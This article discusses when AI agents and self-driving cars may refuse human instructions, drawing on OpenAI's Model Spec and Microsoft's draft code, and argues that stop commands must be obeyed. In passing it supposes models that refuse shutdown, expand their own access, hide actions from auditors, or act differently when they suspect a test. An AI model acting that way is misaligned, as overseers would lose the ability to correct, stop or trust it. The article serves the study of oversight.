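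In one of the Spec's examples, a user who once told ChatGPT not to let them order sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait, because ordering at once would ignore the earlier request and refusing outright would give it too much weight. The user still makes the final decision, but with the earlier request in mind. thezvi argues that people should be able to bind themselves more tightly, by giving an instruction that takes real effort to undo. That would give the machine more power to refuse, although the user would have granted that power.

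OpenAI gave another reason for limiting the model's discretion in an earlier explanation of its approach. It argued that training models to choose which instructions to obey, based on the company's view of what is good for society, would make OpenAI a judge of morality "at a very broad level". A carmaker doesn't take on that role when it programs a car to refuse a path through a parked van.

The best counterargument is that a fully obedient agent is only as safe as the person instructing it. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft accepts full obedience. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for the models it builds itself. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) explains that the Code comes first, then the policies of the organisation running the model, then the user's instructions. Neither the organisation nor the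 user can unlock help with, for example, chemical weapons or offensive cyberattacks. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* says the model has to fail a task if finishing it would break a rule.

In these cases the machine can overrule its user, but it does so by applying a limit that people wrote. This is easier to defend than a general right to overrule users, because outsiders can read the limits and test whether the model follows them. No set of tests could cover every disagreement between a general agent and its user.

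A declaration on "pro-human" AI from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, goes further. It calls for humans to have the authority and capacity to "override AI systems". Read literally, this would apply both to a Waymo that rejects an agent's path and to a model that refuses to help with a weapon. The demand makes more sense if it requires some accountable person to be able to change or stop the system, rather than every user to be able to overrule every refusal.

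### Refusing advice and refusing to stop

A designer can let a machine refuse unsafe hints but forbid it to refuse stop commands. Refusing a hint means declining to do something, while refusing to stop means carrying on against a person's wishes. California's rules already take this approach for cars, since the ADS may reject a remote assistant's advice but the assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop.

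| What the person sends | May the machine refuse? | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| "Take this path" or "Go ahead" | Yes, if it detects a danger or a broken rule | Stay put or ask again |
| "Stop" | No | Choose the safest way to stop, within a time limit |
| "Undo what you did" | Yes, if undoing it would cause harm | Treat it as a new action |

Microsoft's draft makes the same distinction. Its models may refuse harmful requests, but they must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They also must not expand their own access, hide their actions from human auditors, or keep working after their authorisation expires. Organisations that use the models can't switch these requirements off.

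OpenAI's Model Spec now has a similar section at "Root" level, the highest of five. No instruction in a conversation can override it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) compares it with the August version, which prohibited models from making escape from shutdown a goal but had no separate principle on cooperating with oversight. The model must now accept monitoring, correction, replacement and shutdown by people with the authority to order them, and must obey an instruction to pause. If it disagrees, it should object through a legitimate channel, where one exists.

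The Spec's reason is that the model's judgement can be wrong even when the model is confident. This is also a reason not to let a machine decide which stop commands to obey.

A machine that can refuse stop commands would have to be very accurate to do better than one that always obeys. As a rough calculation, suppose people send 1,000 stop commands, of which 10 are mistakes. Obeying a mistaken command loses 10 units, while ignoring a correct one loses 1,000. A machine that always obeys loses 100 units in total. A machine that refused all 10 mistaken commands, but also 1% of the 990 correct ones, would avoid that loss but lose about 9,900 units. Refusing would reduce the total loss only if the machine wrongly refused fewer than about 1 in 9,900 correct commands.

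The calculation assumes that the machine's errors are accidental, but a model that had learned a harmful goal might refuse precisely the most important commands.

The result changes if stopping is dangerous. If each mistaken command could bring down an aircraft and lose 1,000 units, refusal would be worthwhile at an error rate of up to about 1%. The better remedy is to define "stop" for an aircraft as landing safely rather than cutting the motor. The machine can then choose where to land but must still land.

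Software has a similar problem, because a job stopped halfway can leave files or data in disorder. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) describes a planned Microsoft test that checks whether a model stops a file transfer without undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. Leaving those steps in place is sensible, since deleting the copied files might destroy the only good copy, and the person can decide what to undo once the transfer has stopped.

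A company also has to establish who may order a vehicle or software agent to stop. An intruder who could send a stop command to every car in a fleet could block a city, and a forged message could halt a software agent in the middle of urgent work. It is better to verify the sender with ordinary security checks, such as digital signatures, than to rely on the model's judgment of whether the order is legitimate. A company can also stop a software agent without its cooperation by cutting off its passwords and computing access. The company has to do the same for any other agents to which that agent has passed work.

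Neither document is yet evidence of how the models behave. Microsoft had not trained its current models on the draft, and plans to use a revised version from 2027. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not fully reflect the new Spec. Microsoft's published test examples are synthetic conversations written with one of its own models. A model that agrees to stop in a conversation may still carry on when it is running a real transfer. So a proper test would interrupt working agents at random points and measure how long they take to stop and what they do in the meantime.

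Such a test is useful only if the model behaves the same way when it suspects it is being tested. To encourage this, the Model Spec requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task appears to be a simulation. thezvi points out that the rule should cover all the effects of an action, because a model could otherwise treat the main effect as pretend.
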